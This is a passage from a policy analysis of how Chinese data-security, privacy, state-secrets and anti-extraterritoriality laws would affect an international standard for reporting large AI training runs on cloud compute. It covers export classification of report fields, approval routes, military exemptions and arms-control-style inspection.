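On the relaxed reading, the technical fields are ordinary business records. A provider needs the number of chips and the dates to write an invoice, and a leaked invoice would mainly hurt the provider and its customer. Chinese developers sometimes publish such facts. DeepSeek disclosed in its December 2024 technical report that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly an eighth of the sample run. If Beijing considered every such figure important data, DeepSeek could not simply have posted it online.

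The strict reading is based on who requests the information and how much they request. Developers choose what to publish, usually after a model is finished, whereas the customer standard would require notice of every large run, including those that companies prefer to keep quiet. The reports would show the state of an industry that Beijing considers strategic, and both the national standard and the telecom guide give officials grounds to classify the reports. Beijing was already protective of its 2025 compute census, which apparently named no customers.

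The relaxed reading seems more convincing for a single report about an ordinary company, and the strict reading for a continuous feed. Single reports about the leading labs fall in between, and a cautious officer would ask MIIT before sending one.

### Lists for free-trade zones and vehicles

Free-trade zones can issue "negative lists" of data that need an export procedure. Companies in the zone can export any data not on the list without an assessment, contract or certification. A list needs provincial-level approval and is then filed with the central cybersecurity and data authorities, according to CADE's *China releases updated guidelines on data outbound security management*. Under Guangdong's rules, the provincial police and state security departments help run the system. Other zones can adopt an existing list for the same industry, according to Hunton's *China Publishes Q&A on Administrative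 Policies for the Security of Cross-Border Transfers*.

Beijing's 2025 list covers nine sectors, which do not include cloud services or compute. A cloud company probably cannot treat this omission as permission to send the records abroad, because the national rules still apply to a sector without a list. The list's section on AI training data covers source code, foundation-model data and test data related to industrial competitiveness. The sample report contains none of these.

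The banking section is a more promising precedent. It appears to let banks in the zone send sensitive details of fewer than 100,000 customers and beneficial owners abroad for due diligence or to prevent money laundering, without using any of the three routes. Beijing has therefore relaxed its data export rules for customer checks in one industry. A similar entry for compute would cover the owners named in every report China is likely to produce.

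The closest model for the technical fields is a set of vehicle-data guidelines that eight ministries put into effect in July 2026. According to a summary on Mondaq, the guidelines identify important data by business activity, such as research, manufacturing or software updates. They count remote access from abroad as an export, so keeping the reports on a server in China and letting foreign officials log in would not avoid the rules. Applicants for an assessment describe the type and scale of their data but do not have to submit the data itself.

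The guidelines also list nine exemptions. One covers international standards, research and certification work, and others cover security flaws and incidents that companies have reported to MIIT or another regulator. A compute catalogue could likewise exempt training-run reports that companies had first submitted to MIIT. It might divide the data as follows.

| Activity | Free to export | Important data |
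|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips | Customer's credit code, contract dates, compute within a broad range | Exact chip counts at key facilities |
| Training a model | Notice that a run has passed the threshold, and its general purpose | Source code, model designs and unpublished test results |
| Running a site | Province or public address | Floor plans, power systems and security measures |
| Collecting reports | National totals that the government has published | The full set of reports |

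### One report and the national set

The sample run uses 10 EFLOPS, less than half a per cent of the official national total. A foreign reader of its report would learn about one customer at one site. If that reader had all the reports, each with the same fields, they could also compare labs, follow their growth and see which regions supply them.

Chinese rules account for this difference. A company must consider precision, scale and coverage, among other factors, when it grades data, and the telecom guide includes data derived by combining other data. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* describes measures, in force since August 2026, that require holders of important data to assess their risks every year. Those assessments should cover what outsiders could learn by aggregating the data. The archive building up at a foreign secretariat could therefore look risky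 even if each transfer looked harmless.

Under the customs section of the Beijing list, the records of a key company in AI or chip manufacturing become important data once an exporter handles a quarter of that company's customs records for the year, or more than 1,000 declarations. A drafter could propose a similar limit for compute, but a single report could then exceed the one-quarter threshold, because an AI lab may start only three or four very large training runs in a year, while a manufacturer may file thousands of customs declarations.

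Reporting compute in broad ranges would help more than limiting the number of reports. If a report gave only a range for a run, such as 10^25 to 10^26 operations, a foreign authority would know that the run had passed the EU threshold but could not work out China's total number of chips from the reports. MIIT could keep the exact figure.

### Core data and state secrets

Core data are the part of important data that bears most directly on national security, the foundations of the economy or other major state interests. No field in a single commercial report seems to reach that level. The full national set might, because it would cover most of a strategic industry in detail, and a finding of serious harm to national security is enough to classify data as core. The March 2024 provisions set rules for personal information and important data but include no special route for core data. A decision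 to release core data would probably have to come from well above the CAC.

State secrets work differently, because information becomes a state secret through an official decision. The telecom guide leaves state secrets, military data and government data to other rules. A commercial customer's order is unlikely to be secret, though it might be if the customer does defence work. But MIIT could decide that the reports it collected were secret when taken together, even if each began as an ordinary business record. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, requires state bodies to strengthen protection of data that become secret when combined. According to Zhou and colleagues, the industrial guide treats even unclassified source material for classified documents as important data. If officials used training-run reports to write a secret assessment of the AI industry, the reports could become harder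 to export.

### The sample report, field by field

The table assumes that a large licensed cloud is reporting on one commercial customer with no state or military links.

| Field | Likely class | Export procedure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer name and ID | General data | None | High |
| Beneficial owner | Personal information, sensitive if it includes an identity number | None for names below 100,000 people; contract or certification for a few identity numbers | Medium |
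| Payment source | General data for a company account | None | Fairly high |
| Chip type and number | Possibly important at a key facility | Security assessment, unless the report uses broad ranges | Low |
| Site | General if the address is public | None for a public address | Medium |
| Dates | General | None | Fairly high |
| Purpose | General if brief | None | Fairly high |
| Weight security | Probably important if detailed | Security assessment, or a simple statement that protections exist | Medium |
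| All reports nationwide | Important, possibly core | At least a security assessment | Fairly high |

If the cloud provider operates critical information infrastructure, or if a ministry sends the report, sending the beneficial-owner field abroad requires a security assessment even when the field contains only names. The standard's drafters could avoid this by leaving owners out of the version that goes abroad and having the Chinese authority look them up on request.

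The standard needs chip numbers more than any other field, because the size of a run is calculated from them, but they are also the field least certain to be allowed out of China. If they can't be sent, the obvious fallback is for the provider to calculate the operations itself and report only the range the run fell into. A foreign authority would then find the calculation harder to check.

### The decision that would settle the classification

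The clearest solution would be for MIIT and the CAC to publish a compute catalogue jointly, because if only one of them issued it, providers would still be exposed to the other. The catalogue would have to classify each field, set a limit for aggregated reports and exempt the agreed version of the report from assessment. MIIT could do part of this by revising its telecom guide, but labs without a telecom licence would need a matching change in the industrial guide.

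A free-trade-zone list would be quicker and could serve as a trial. But it would not bind regulators elsewhere in China, and if only some providers could use it, the national reports would have gaps.

An international agreement could settle whether the personal fields may leave China. Article 38 of the PIPL lets exporters of personal information follow the conditions in a treaty that China has joined. That clause does not cover data on chips or sites, so China would still need the catalogue for those fields. Foreign negotiators should ask to see the catalogue before they sign, while Beijing still has a reason to write it narrowly.

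## Sending a report to a foreign authority

Suppose MIIT and the CAC publish a compute catalogue that clears every field of the sample report for export. Alibaba could then send the report to its own office in Singapore, but it would still need approval to send it to the US Commerce Department. Export clearance depends mainly on what the data are, but Article 36 of the DSL and Article 41 of the PIPL add a separate approval requirement that depends on who receives them.

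### What the two articles forbid

| | DSL Article 36 | PIPL Article 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any organisation or individual in China | Anyone who decides how to use personal information |
| Data | All data stored in China | Personal information stored in China |
| Forbidden recipients | Foreign judicial and law-enforcement bodies | The same |
| Who can approve | The "competent authorities" | The same |
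| Highest fine for a company | 5 million yuan | 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's revenue |
| Highest fine for a responsible employee | 500,000 yuan | 1 million yuan |

The DSL column follows the official English text, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021). The PIPL column follows Creemers and Webster's translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

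Article 36 has no exemption for small volumes or harmless data, so sending even a customer's registered name requires approval. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) notes that the article also binds multinationals operating in China. Amazon's technical company in Beijing and the American carmaker's Chinese subsidiary would both have to comply.

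The ban applies even if no foreign agency has asked for the data. According to Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, the final text dropped an earlier condition that the agency must have requested it. The firm concluded that companies need approval for voluntary disclosures, and even for financial filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On that reading, providers would also need approval for the training-run reports they would file routinely under a common standard.

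The usual DSL fine is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the maximum rises to 5 million yuan and the authorities can also revoke the provider's licence. The PIPL's maximum is far higher, at 5 per cent of annual revenue, which would be 5 billion yuan for a company with revenue of 100 billion. A provider that leaves the beneficial owners out of a report therefore removes most of its exposure to fines.

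It is unclear who grants the approval. Chambers expects it to involve at least one of the Ministry of Justice, the CAC and the sector regulator, which for a cloud company is MIIT. A provider might have to apply to all three to find out which one decides.

### Whether BIS or an international body counts

Neither article defines a law-enforcement body. The Chinese term, *zhifa*, covers regulators that inspect and fine companies as well as the police, and Global Law Office evidently read it broadly, since the SEC is a securities regulator. That reading also covers BIS. BIS employs agents who investigate and arrest people for export offences, and these agents and BIS's licensing staff can share files. A careful provider would therefore assume that Article 36 applies, even though it could argue that the licensing staff only process paperwork.

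A technical agency such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has no such powers, so a report sent there might not need approval. But the institute and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so Beijing would want proof that the institute did not pass the reports on.

There is a stronger argument that the articles do not cover reports to an international secretariat, because the Chinese text of both refers to the agencies of a foreign country, and a secretariat does not belong to one. Chinese drafters can name international organisations when they mean to include them, as they did in the Commerce Ministry's June 2026 rules on supply-chain investigations, translated by the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC (2026). A secretariat that could neither investigate nor punish anyone would probably fall outside Article 36, unless member governments' enforcement agencies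 had access to its files. No published Chinese decision appears to settle the point.

### Decree 834 on supply chains

The State Council published two decrees in April 2026 that give Beijing further grounds to object to foreign requests for information. Article 13 of Decree 834, which concerns the security of industrial and supply chains, restricts investigations and other information gathering about those chains inside China.

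Lawyers disagree about how much Article 13 adds to existing law. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) says Article 13 restates existing bans, including those in the DSL, the Anti-Espionage Law and the Statistics Law, and considers ordinary due diligence unlikely to violate it. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) sees a direct conflict with Western supply-chain audits and advises companies to consider pausing them. Debevoise's reading fits the text better because Article 13 applies when the information gathering breaks other Chinese rules, as The Strategist's *There's value in supply-chain knowledge. China wants to control it* also explains.

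A report that complied with the DSL would then not breach Decree 834, while one that breached Article 36 of the DSL could breach the decree too. But the older bans are broad. In 2023 Chinese authorities fined the Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, about $1.5 million under the Statistics Law, reportedly over supply-chain research on Xinjiang.

Decree 834 also lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal transactions with Chinese firms or discriminate against them. A foreign cloud provider that cut off a Chinese customer for refusing to name its owners could face an investigation. An international secretariat could also face one under the June rules, which let the Commerce Ministry demand documents and conduct inspections abroad unless the host country objects. The ministry can close a case once the target and China have agreed on a solution.

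### Decree 835 and the first blocking order

Decree 835 targets what the Chinese government calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, meaning foreign laws or investigations that reach too far into Chinese affairs. The Ministry of Justice decides which foreign measures qualify, considering international law, the harm to China, and whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection to the conduct. Once the ministry announces that a measure qualifies, nobody may carry it out or help others do so.

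CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, explains that a company faces administrative penalties only if it defies a prohibition order addressed to it. Before that, the main risk is a lawsuit from a Chinese company that has lost money. Morgan Lewis cites a claim under an older sanctions law that ended in a settlement of 99.7 million yuan, about twenty times the highest fine under Article 36.

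The ministry has made two findings, both against EU investigations into foreign subsidies. The first, in May 2026, concerned Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the second, in August, concerned the online retailer JD.com. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, the August announcement did not challenge the EU's right to review JD.com's case and appeared to target demands for extensive information about activities inside China. Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026), in *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction*, expect other foreign regulators to risk similar findings if they demand data in China without a genuine link to the matter.

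These cases are the closest precedent for a training-run report because a foreign authority sought business records held in China. But the EU acted alone and asked for a lot of information. Beijing would find it much harder to call a standard improper if it had signed that standard and the report had eight fixed fields.

The Commerce Ministry issued the first blocking order on 2 May 2026, less than three weeks after Beijing published Decree 835, but it did so under rules from 2021. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the order forbids Chinese companies and citizens to recognise, enforce or comply with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners accused of handling Iranian oil.

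The Commerce Ministry's older blocking rules, from 2021, cover foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in third countries. The American remote access rule can do this, for example by stopping a Shanghai company from renting chips in Malaysia. A Chinese company that meets such a restriction must report it to the ministry within 30 days. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures shortly before the American rule took effect. Beijing does not appear to have issued a blocking order against the rule.

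On 30 November three US agencies warned that companies could face penalties under Decree 834 for due diligence and under Decree 835 for complying with export controls (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that the measures were defensive and that law-abiding companies had nothing to worry about (Xinhua, *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China*, 2026). Neither account helps a provider much. The published findings and the blocking order do not involve a company that answered questions about its customers.

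### An American question about ownership

Suppose a Chinese cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia with American chips and rents 1,000 of them to a firm registered in Singapore. BIS suspects that the firm's ultimate parent is in Shanghai and asks the cloud company who owns it. The cloud company keeps its customer files in Hangzhou. Its staff there could break Chinese law in several ways:

- If they send BIS the parent's name and registration number without approval, they probably breach Article 36 of the DSL.
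- If they add the names of the beneficial owners, they probably breach Article 41 of the PIPL too, and the possible fine rises sharply.
- If they pay an investigator to get the owners' names out of the closed national register, they could breach Article 13 of Decree 834.
- If Beijing has already blocked the remote access rule or declared it improper, even an answer with harmless data could be unlawful, and the customer could sue.

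A cloud company that stays silent also takes a risk, because BIS can treat an unresolved warning sign as knowledge and the company could lose its supply of chips. A promise to the chip seller to cooperate with American inquiries would not protect the company in China. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* warns that a Chinese company in this position may have to choose between breaking its contract and breaking Chinese law.

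The cloud company may be able to report without using data stored in China, because BIS needs to know only where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. That location is often public, so staff in Malaysia could look it up without opening the Hangzhou file. Article 36 also covers only data stored in China, which gives Chinese cloud companies a reason to keep overseas customers' files overseas. Neither approach works for a customer inside China whose owners are not public.

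### Three lawful routes

**Case-by-case approval** needs no new agreement. The provider asks the Chinese authorities for permission before each report goes to a foreign authority.

Article 36 sets no deadline for a decision. The CAC has 45 working days to complete an ordinary export assessment, and it can take longer. If an Article 36 decision also took 45 working days, or about nine weeks, a foreign authority would receive the sample report about 63 days into a 90-day run. The 2024 American proposal gave a provider 15 days to file.

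The number of applications would also be a problem. If 300 customers each started one reportable run a quarter, providers would file 1,200 applications a year. The CAC had completed only 44 assessments of important data by March 2025. A standing approval for an agreed set of fields would be more practical, and Article 36 does not clearly rule one out.

Case-by-case approval is also the least dependable route, since officials can refuse whenever relations are bad. Decree 835 has its own exemption procedure, but CMS found no public precedent for it. Debevoise reads the procedure as open only to Chinese citizens and organisations, including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries. A provider might need both the approval and the exemption. CMS thinks the DSL and the decree can apply in parallel, while Debevoise believes the DSL prevails where it already governs a subject.

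A **regulator-to-regulator channel** avoids most of these problems. The provider reports to MIIT, which sends the agreed fields to its foreign counterpart. The provider doesn't need to seek approval because it gives nothing to a foreign body. Chinese and American regulators already use such a channel for audit inspections.

A reporting channel set up by a memorandum between two agencies could be fast, because a computer could forward a standard form within days, although the beneficial owners' names would still need a security assessment. But the channel would be easy to close, because such a memorandum usually binds neither government, and either could stop sending reports during a dispute over chips or Taiwan.

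A treaty would take the longest to negotiate but would give the firmest legal basis. Treaties override several provisions of Chinese law, and reciprocity overrides some, meaning that China treats a foreign state as that state treats China.

| Chinese rule | Effect of a treaty or agreement | Effect of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| DSL Article 36 and PIPL Article 41 | Authorities handle foreign requests under its terms | An alternative basis for handling requests |
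| PIPL Article 38 | Exporters may follow its conditions for personal information | None |
| 2021 blocking rules | Do not apply to foreign measures that it provides for | None |
| Decree 835 | One way to settle rival claims of jurisdiction | A basis for China's own claims |

Han Kun reads Article 36 as requiring approval only where no treaty, agreement or reciprocity applies. But the article mentions treaties and reciprocity in a sentence about how Chinese authorities handle foreign requests, and the next sentence bans unapproved disclosure without exception. A treaty should therefore state that it gives the approval, so providers do not have to rely on Han Kun's reading.

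Article 36 refers to "treaties or agreements", so an agreement less formal than a treaty might be enough. The United States and China have had one on legal assistance in criminal cases since 2001, and it did not need a vote in the US Senate. It covers individual criminal cases, so it could not support routine reports. Such an agreement may also be unreliable, since China suspended cooperation on criminal cases in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

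The regulator-to-regulator channel, backed by a short intergovernmental agreement, looks best for a first version. Case-by-case approval could remain for unusual requests, such as one for a customer's full ownership records.

### Sending American and European reports to China

Beijing would expect to receive reports as well as send them. American law places few limits on a provider sending reports to China. The Justice Department's data security rule, in force since April 2025, restricts commercial deals that give China access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. The threshold for ordinary identifiers is 100,000 people in a year. A provider would have to report on 25,000 customers to reach it if each had four beneficial owners. A separate 2024 law on data brokers probably does not apply to a cloud company that reports on its own customers without payment.

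On paper, the Stored Communications Act would let Amazon send the sample report to the Chinese government more freely than to the American government. The Act generally bars cloud companies from giving customer records to American government bodies without legal process, but it does not count foreign governments as government bodies. Companies may disclose records to others, including foreign governments, as long as the records do not include the contents of communications.

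American officials have less freedom to share reports, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorises it. If providers sent their reports to the Commerce Department, the department would need clear authority to forward them abroad, preferably from Congress.

European law is closer to China's. Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, makes a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data enforceable only if the order is based on an international agreement. A company may have other grounds for the transfer, but they are hard to establish for China. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros, mostly for letting staff in China see European users' data without showing that the data had equivalent protection.

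Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has also protected the report's technical fields, by requiring cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if that would conflict with EU or national law. An international agreement would help with both EU laws, as it would with the DSL.

### Wording that would remove the conflict

A standard could avoid most of these conflicts if it never required a provider to report to a foreign government. The main clauses might say:

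- A provider reports only to the authority of the country where the chips are.
- That authority sends the agreed fields to its counterparts, and each government approves these transfers in advance under its own data laws.
- A foreign authority that wants more information asks the authority that holds the report, and may not ask the provider or its parent company.
- The recipient may not pass a report to police, prosecutors or export-control officials, or use it to enforce sanctions.
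- The parties treat these transfers as made under an international agreement and will not penalise anyone for making them.

The fourth clause would be the hardest for Washington to accept, because it would stop BIS from using a report that revealed an export violation. Without the clause, the recipient would look much more like a law-enforcement body under Article 36.

These clauses would not affect the remote access rule. BIS could still ask the cloud company in Malaysia about its Singapore customer, because it would be asking under American export law. To close the gap, Washington would have to accept a Chinese authority's confirmation of where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS would be reluctant to rely on the Chinese government to identify the companies that the rule restricts.

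## Handling state and military customers

Every government that joined a common standard would want to keep its defence and intelligence work out of the reports, and the United States would insist on this as firmly as China. Deciding where each country's exemption ends would be hard, because a company or computing centre may serve military and civilian customers with the same chips.

### How Western rules leave out their own governments

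The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies it partly by the special position of defence policy under the EU treaties. Because the use must be exclusive, a system sold for both military and civilian use stays under the Act.

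That test is hard to apply to a training run. A developer can say what a finished system is for, but a general-purpose model may later be used in a chatbot, a tax office and a targeting system. The Act's exclusion also refers to "AI systems", while its 10^25 threshold applies to models, so a developer could not be sure that the exclusion covered its run.

"National security" is vague too. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* describes how hard it is to separate national security from public security, which includes ordinary policing, and argues that the exception conflicts with EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law still applied when governments made telecom companies hand over customer data for national security. A cloud company might likewise still have duties under EU law when its customer is an intelligence agency.

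Neither the 2024 proposal nor the remote access rule is aimed at American customers, so American agencies fall outside both without needing an exemption. According to Morrison Foerster, when the remote access rule excuses American companies from its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, the exporter must still report the shipment. A common standard could copy this arrangement, letting a government give up control over a transaction but still learn about it.

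A standard that covered customers of every nationality would force Washington to write an explicit exemption for its own military work. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. These companies run secret work in separate regions cut off from the public internet, and a standard could easily exclude those regions. But American AI labs also train models on commercial clusters and sell those models to the public and the Pentagon. If a Chinese lab's training run counted as military because the lab sold to the military, these American labs' runs would count too.

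### Military customers of civilian firms

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, firms and facilities between civilian and military users. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy.

The best public evidence comes from purchasing records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and focuses on the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of these organisations were companies that reported no state ownership. Those companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions.

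Some of the suppliers are well known. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes documents in which the PLA requests DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs, and AI models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. Defense One (2025) describes JOUAV, whose drones and sensor software could let a fishing boat's crew pick out distant ships at night. The PLA also buys chips. WireScreen (2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records, over 540 of which named specific AI chips, and traced 374 commercial firms behind the transactions.

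Most of these purchases would not make a training run military. An army unit that installs a DeepSeek model is using something DeepSeek trained for the general market, and a common standard would already have required a report on that run. The exemption should therefore depend on who commissions the run. If later military use were enough to exempt a run, Beijing could withhold reports on most of China's leading labs.

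Shared computers are a harder problem. China had 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023 (Hanso 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, built the Tianhe machines at the Tianjin and Guangzhou centres. Civilian scientists and companies use them too, and a civilian university runs the Guangzhou centre. In 2015 the US Commerce Department put these two centres and a third, in Changsha, on its trade blacklist, saying it believed the Tianhe machines served nuclear weapons work. It added four more national centres in 2021, so half are now on the list, though the listings rest on American allegations.

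### The case that fusion is overstated

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials often treated military-civil fusion as an accomplished fact when it was still an ambition. In their view, China was trying to build the kind of ties between the military and commercial industry that the United States already had.

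The purchasing records partly support them. Of the 15 organisations that won the most contracts, 11 were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion policy had brought in the newer suppliers, and many of those suppliers probably have informal links to the state.

The contracts were also small. The 2,090 with a published price were worth $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. At $2 per chip-hour, that would be enough to rent 59 of the sample report's chips for 90 days, far below the 750-chip threshold. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* likewise found small budgets and short timelines in the PLA's requests. Neither study covers classified contracts, so a large secret training project would not appear in either.

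These records show that the PLA buys widely from civilian firms. They contain much less evidence about whether it trains models on those firms' computers, which is what matters for an exemption. In the public evidence, the clearly shared facilities are a limited group of state centres and universities. This is a good reason to write the exemption narrowly, but it does little to justify treating every Chinese cloud as a military site.

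### What the State Secrets Law lets officials withhold

China's seven categories of state secret were already broad before the law was revised in 2024, and NPC Observer's comparison of the two versions, *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), shows that they did not change. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lists secrets about economic development and about science and technology, as well as defence. An exemption for "national security" could therefore cover much more in China than in Europe, so a standard should refer to defence and intelligence bodies instead.

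The revision widened what officials may withhold in other ways:

- State bodies must protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if they leaked.
- In special circumstances, secrecy departments can give more bodies the power to classify information.
- Areas around secret military facilities need stricter secrecy, which could affect the site field for a commercial data centre near a base.
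- Regulators will set up monitoring across departments to enforce the rule on combined data, according to Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection*.

Work secrets matter most for a common standard. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the concept is aimed mainly at government staff. That may reassure foreign companies, but government staff would be sending the reports abroad. Once MIIT held a report on an ordinary company, an official could call the report a work secret without showing that it met the test for a state secret. The law leaves the detailed rules on work secrets to separate measures. China would need to state in those measures or in the agreement that the agreed fields are not work secrets.

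Other rules discourage excessive secrecy. Since May 2025, the National Administration of State Secrets Protection has required officials to classify precisely and as little as possible. The law also provides for punishing officials whose wrongful classification has serious consequences. But a cautious official is likely to fear a leak more than being accused of overclassifying.

MIIT could not settle the military boundary by itself. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decides what counts as a military secret and writes the PLA's secrecy rules. MIIT answers to the State Council and has no authority over the commission. A foreign negotiator would therefore need the commission's consent to any clause on military customers, even if MIIT had agreed to everything else.

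### How much compute one exempt centre could hide

Suppose a shared centre has 30,000 of the sample chips and a military customer uses 3,000 of them. Exempting only that customer would remove 3,000 chips from the reports, while exempting the whole centre would remove all 30,000. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation all year. Its last row uses Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus only to show the scale of a large site, and nothing suggests that the military uses the campus.

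| What the exemption covers | Chips | Operations in a year | Equivalent runs of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military customer | 3,000 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost 4 |
| The whole centre | 30,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 38 |
| A site as large as Horinger | 81,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 102 |

The whole centre has only 1.4 per cent of China's official AI compute, so leaving it out would hardly change the national total. But it could run three copies of the sample training job at once without a single report. Its 480 million TPP is 40 times the threshold in the remote access rule. It is also about 60 per cent of the 790 million TPP that a Biden-era rule would have allowed many entire countries, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS has since rescinded that rule.

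If all 14 national supercomputing centres were this big and all were exempt, the standard would miss about 19 per cent of the official total. That figure is probably too high, since several centres have older machines built for scientific work. The greater danger is that civilian labs could keep runs secret by renting chips at an exempt centre, which could charge extra for the privacy.

Even the narrow exemption leaves a gap, because the military customer's 3,000 chips could train a model past the EU threshold in 96 days. Better drafting will not close that gap unless governments agree to report military runs.

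### Four ways to write the exemption

A full exemption for anything a government calls defence or intelligence work would be the easiest to agree on, but it would leave out the runs that worry Washington most. BIS justified the remote access rule by saying that advanced models could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Each government would decide alone what to exempt, and the others would not know that anything had been left out.

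A **declared-sites** rule would limit the exemption to places a government had listed in advance. Everyone could then see how many sites were exempt, and a sudden addition would raise questions. This works for a base that only the military uses, but at a shared centre it would also hide the civilian customers unless the clause kept them reportable.

China also has a strong reason not to list shared centres. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS licenses H200-class chips to China on conditions that include controls against military use. If a centre that had bought such chips appeared on a list of military sites, the listing would be evidence that it had broken those conditions. Beijing would be unlikely to declare any site with American chips unless Washington agreed not to use the list for export control.

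**Capacity without names** would reveal less about each customer but more about the site. The centre would report its civilian customers as usual, then state what share of its chips did exempt work, without naming the customer or purpose. In the example, that share is 10 per cent. If the centre also classed the 10,000-chip sample run as exempt, the share would rise to 43 per cent, and a foreign authority could ask why. Reporting a percentage also avoids publishing the chip count, which Chinese officials might class as important data. The weakness is that the centre calculates the figure itself.

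**Inspection with sensitive parts shielded** would let outsiders check it. Arms-control treaties call this managed access.

### What the arms-control treaties allow

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds both China and the United States, has been in force since 1997 and has no general exemption for military sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection" at any site. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It can limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present, and have inspectors enter only a number of buildings they choose at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way.

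Several of these measures would suit a computing centre. Inspectors could ask whether any exempt run had passed 10^25 operations and receive only a yes or no. They could also check the billing logs of randomly chosen racks outside the exempt area. If the centre had reported a tenth of its civilian racks under the wrong customer and the logs were genuine, a check of 30 racks would find at least one misreported rack about 96 per cent of the time. Forged logs would defeat the check, so inspectors would also want power readings and evidence that the military chips were on a separate network.

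Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. If a compute standard relied on challenge inspections alone, none might ever take place, so routine visits to shared centres would be a better basis.

The nuclear Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement, gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to information and sites. A country can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build weapons, and can tell the agency in advance where it expects to need it. Inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. A compute clause must likewise let inspectors confirm that a centre's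 reports include its civilian customers, whatever the centre hides.

The recognised nuclear-weapon states accepted far fewer obligations under the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The American version excludes activities of "direct national security significance" and related locations and information. China's version mostly covers its nuclear dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. These exclusions did limited damage because the protocol was mainly meant to check countries without nuclear weapons. A compute standard would mainly need to check the United States and China, so the same exclusions would leave out much of what the standard was meant to cover.

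### A clause both governments might accept

A workable clause would exempt a run only if a defence or intelligence body had commissioned it. Chinese law already provides some of the paperwork, because state bodies must sign a secrecy agreement with any company they hire for secret work. MIIT could require a centre to show that such an agreement covered the run before claiming the exemption. American agencies could provide an equivalent certificate for a classified contract.

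The standard would not cover sites used only by the military. Shared centres would report their civilian customers in full and give the exempt share as a percentage. Inspectors would visit some of these centres each year under managed access. The first version could begin without the visits if neither military would allow them, but each side would then have to trust the percentages the other government reported.

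## Chinese cloud companies and customers abroad

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also run data centres outside mainland China, and Chinese AI developers rent large numbers of chips abroad from other companies. Host governments can order reports on all these chips without Beijing's agreement. Whether a Chinese cloud company could submit a complete report without breaking Chinese law depends on where it keeps each part of the record.

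### Where the Chinese clouds operate

Cloud companies count their sites in regions and availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network, and a region is a group of zones close enough together for fast links. The table uses a June 2026 announcement by Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud's undated *Global Layout* page, and a list of sites from Tencent Cloud. The totals include mainland China.

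| Company | Regions | Zones | Some locations outside the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 32 | 105 | Singapore, Malaysia, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Dubai, Mexico |
| Huawei Cloud | 34 | 103 | Singapore, Thailand, Ireland, Mexico |
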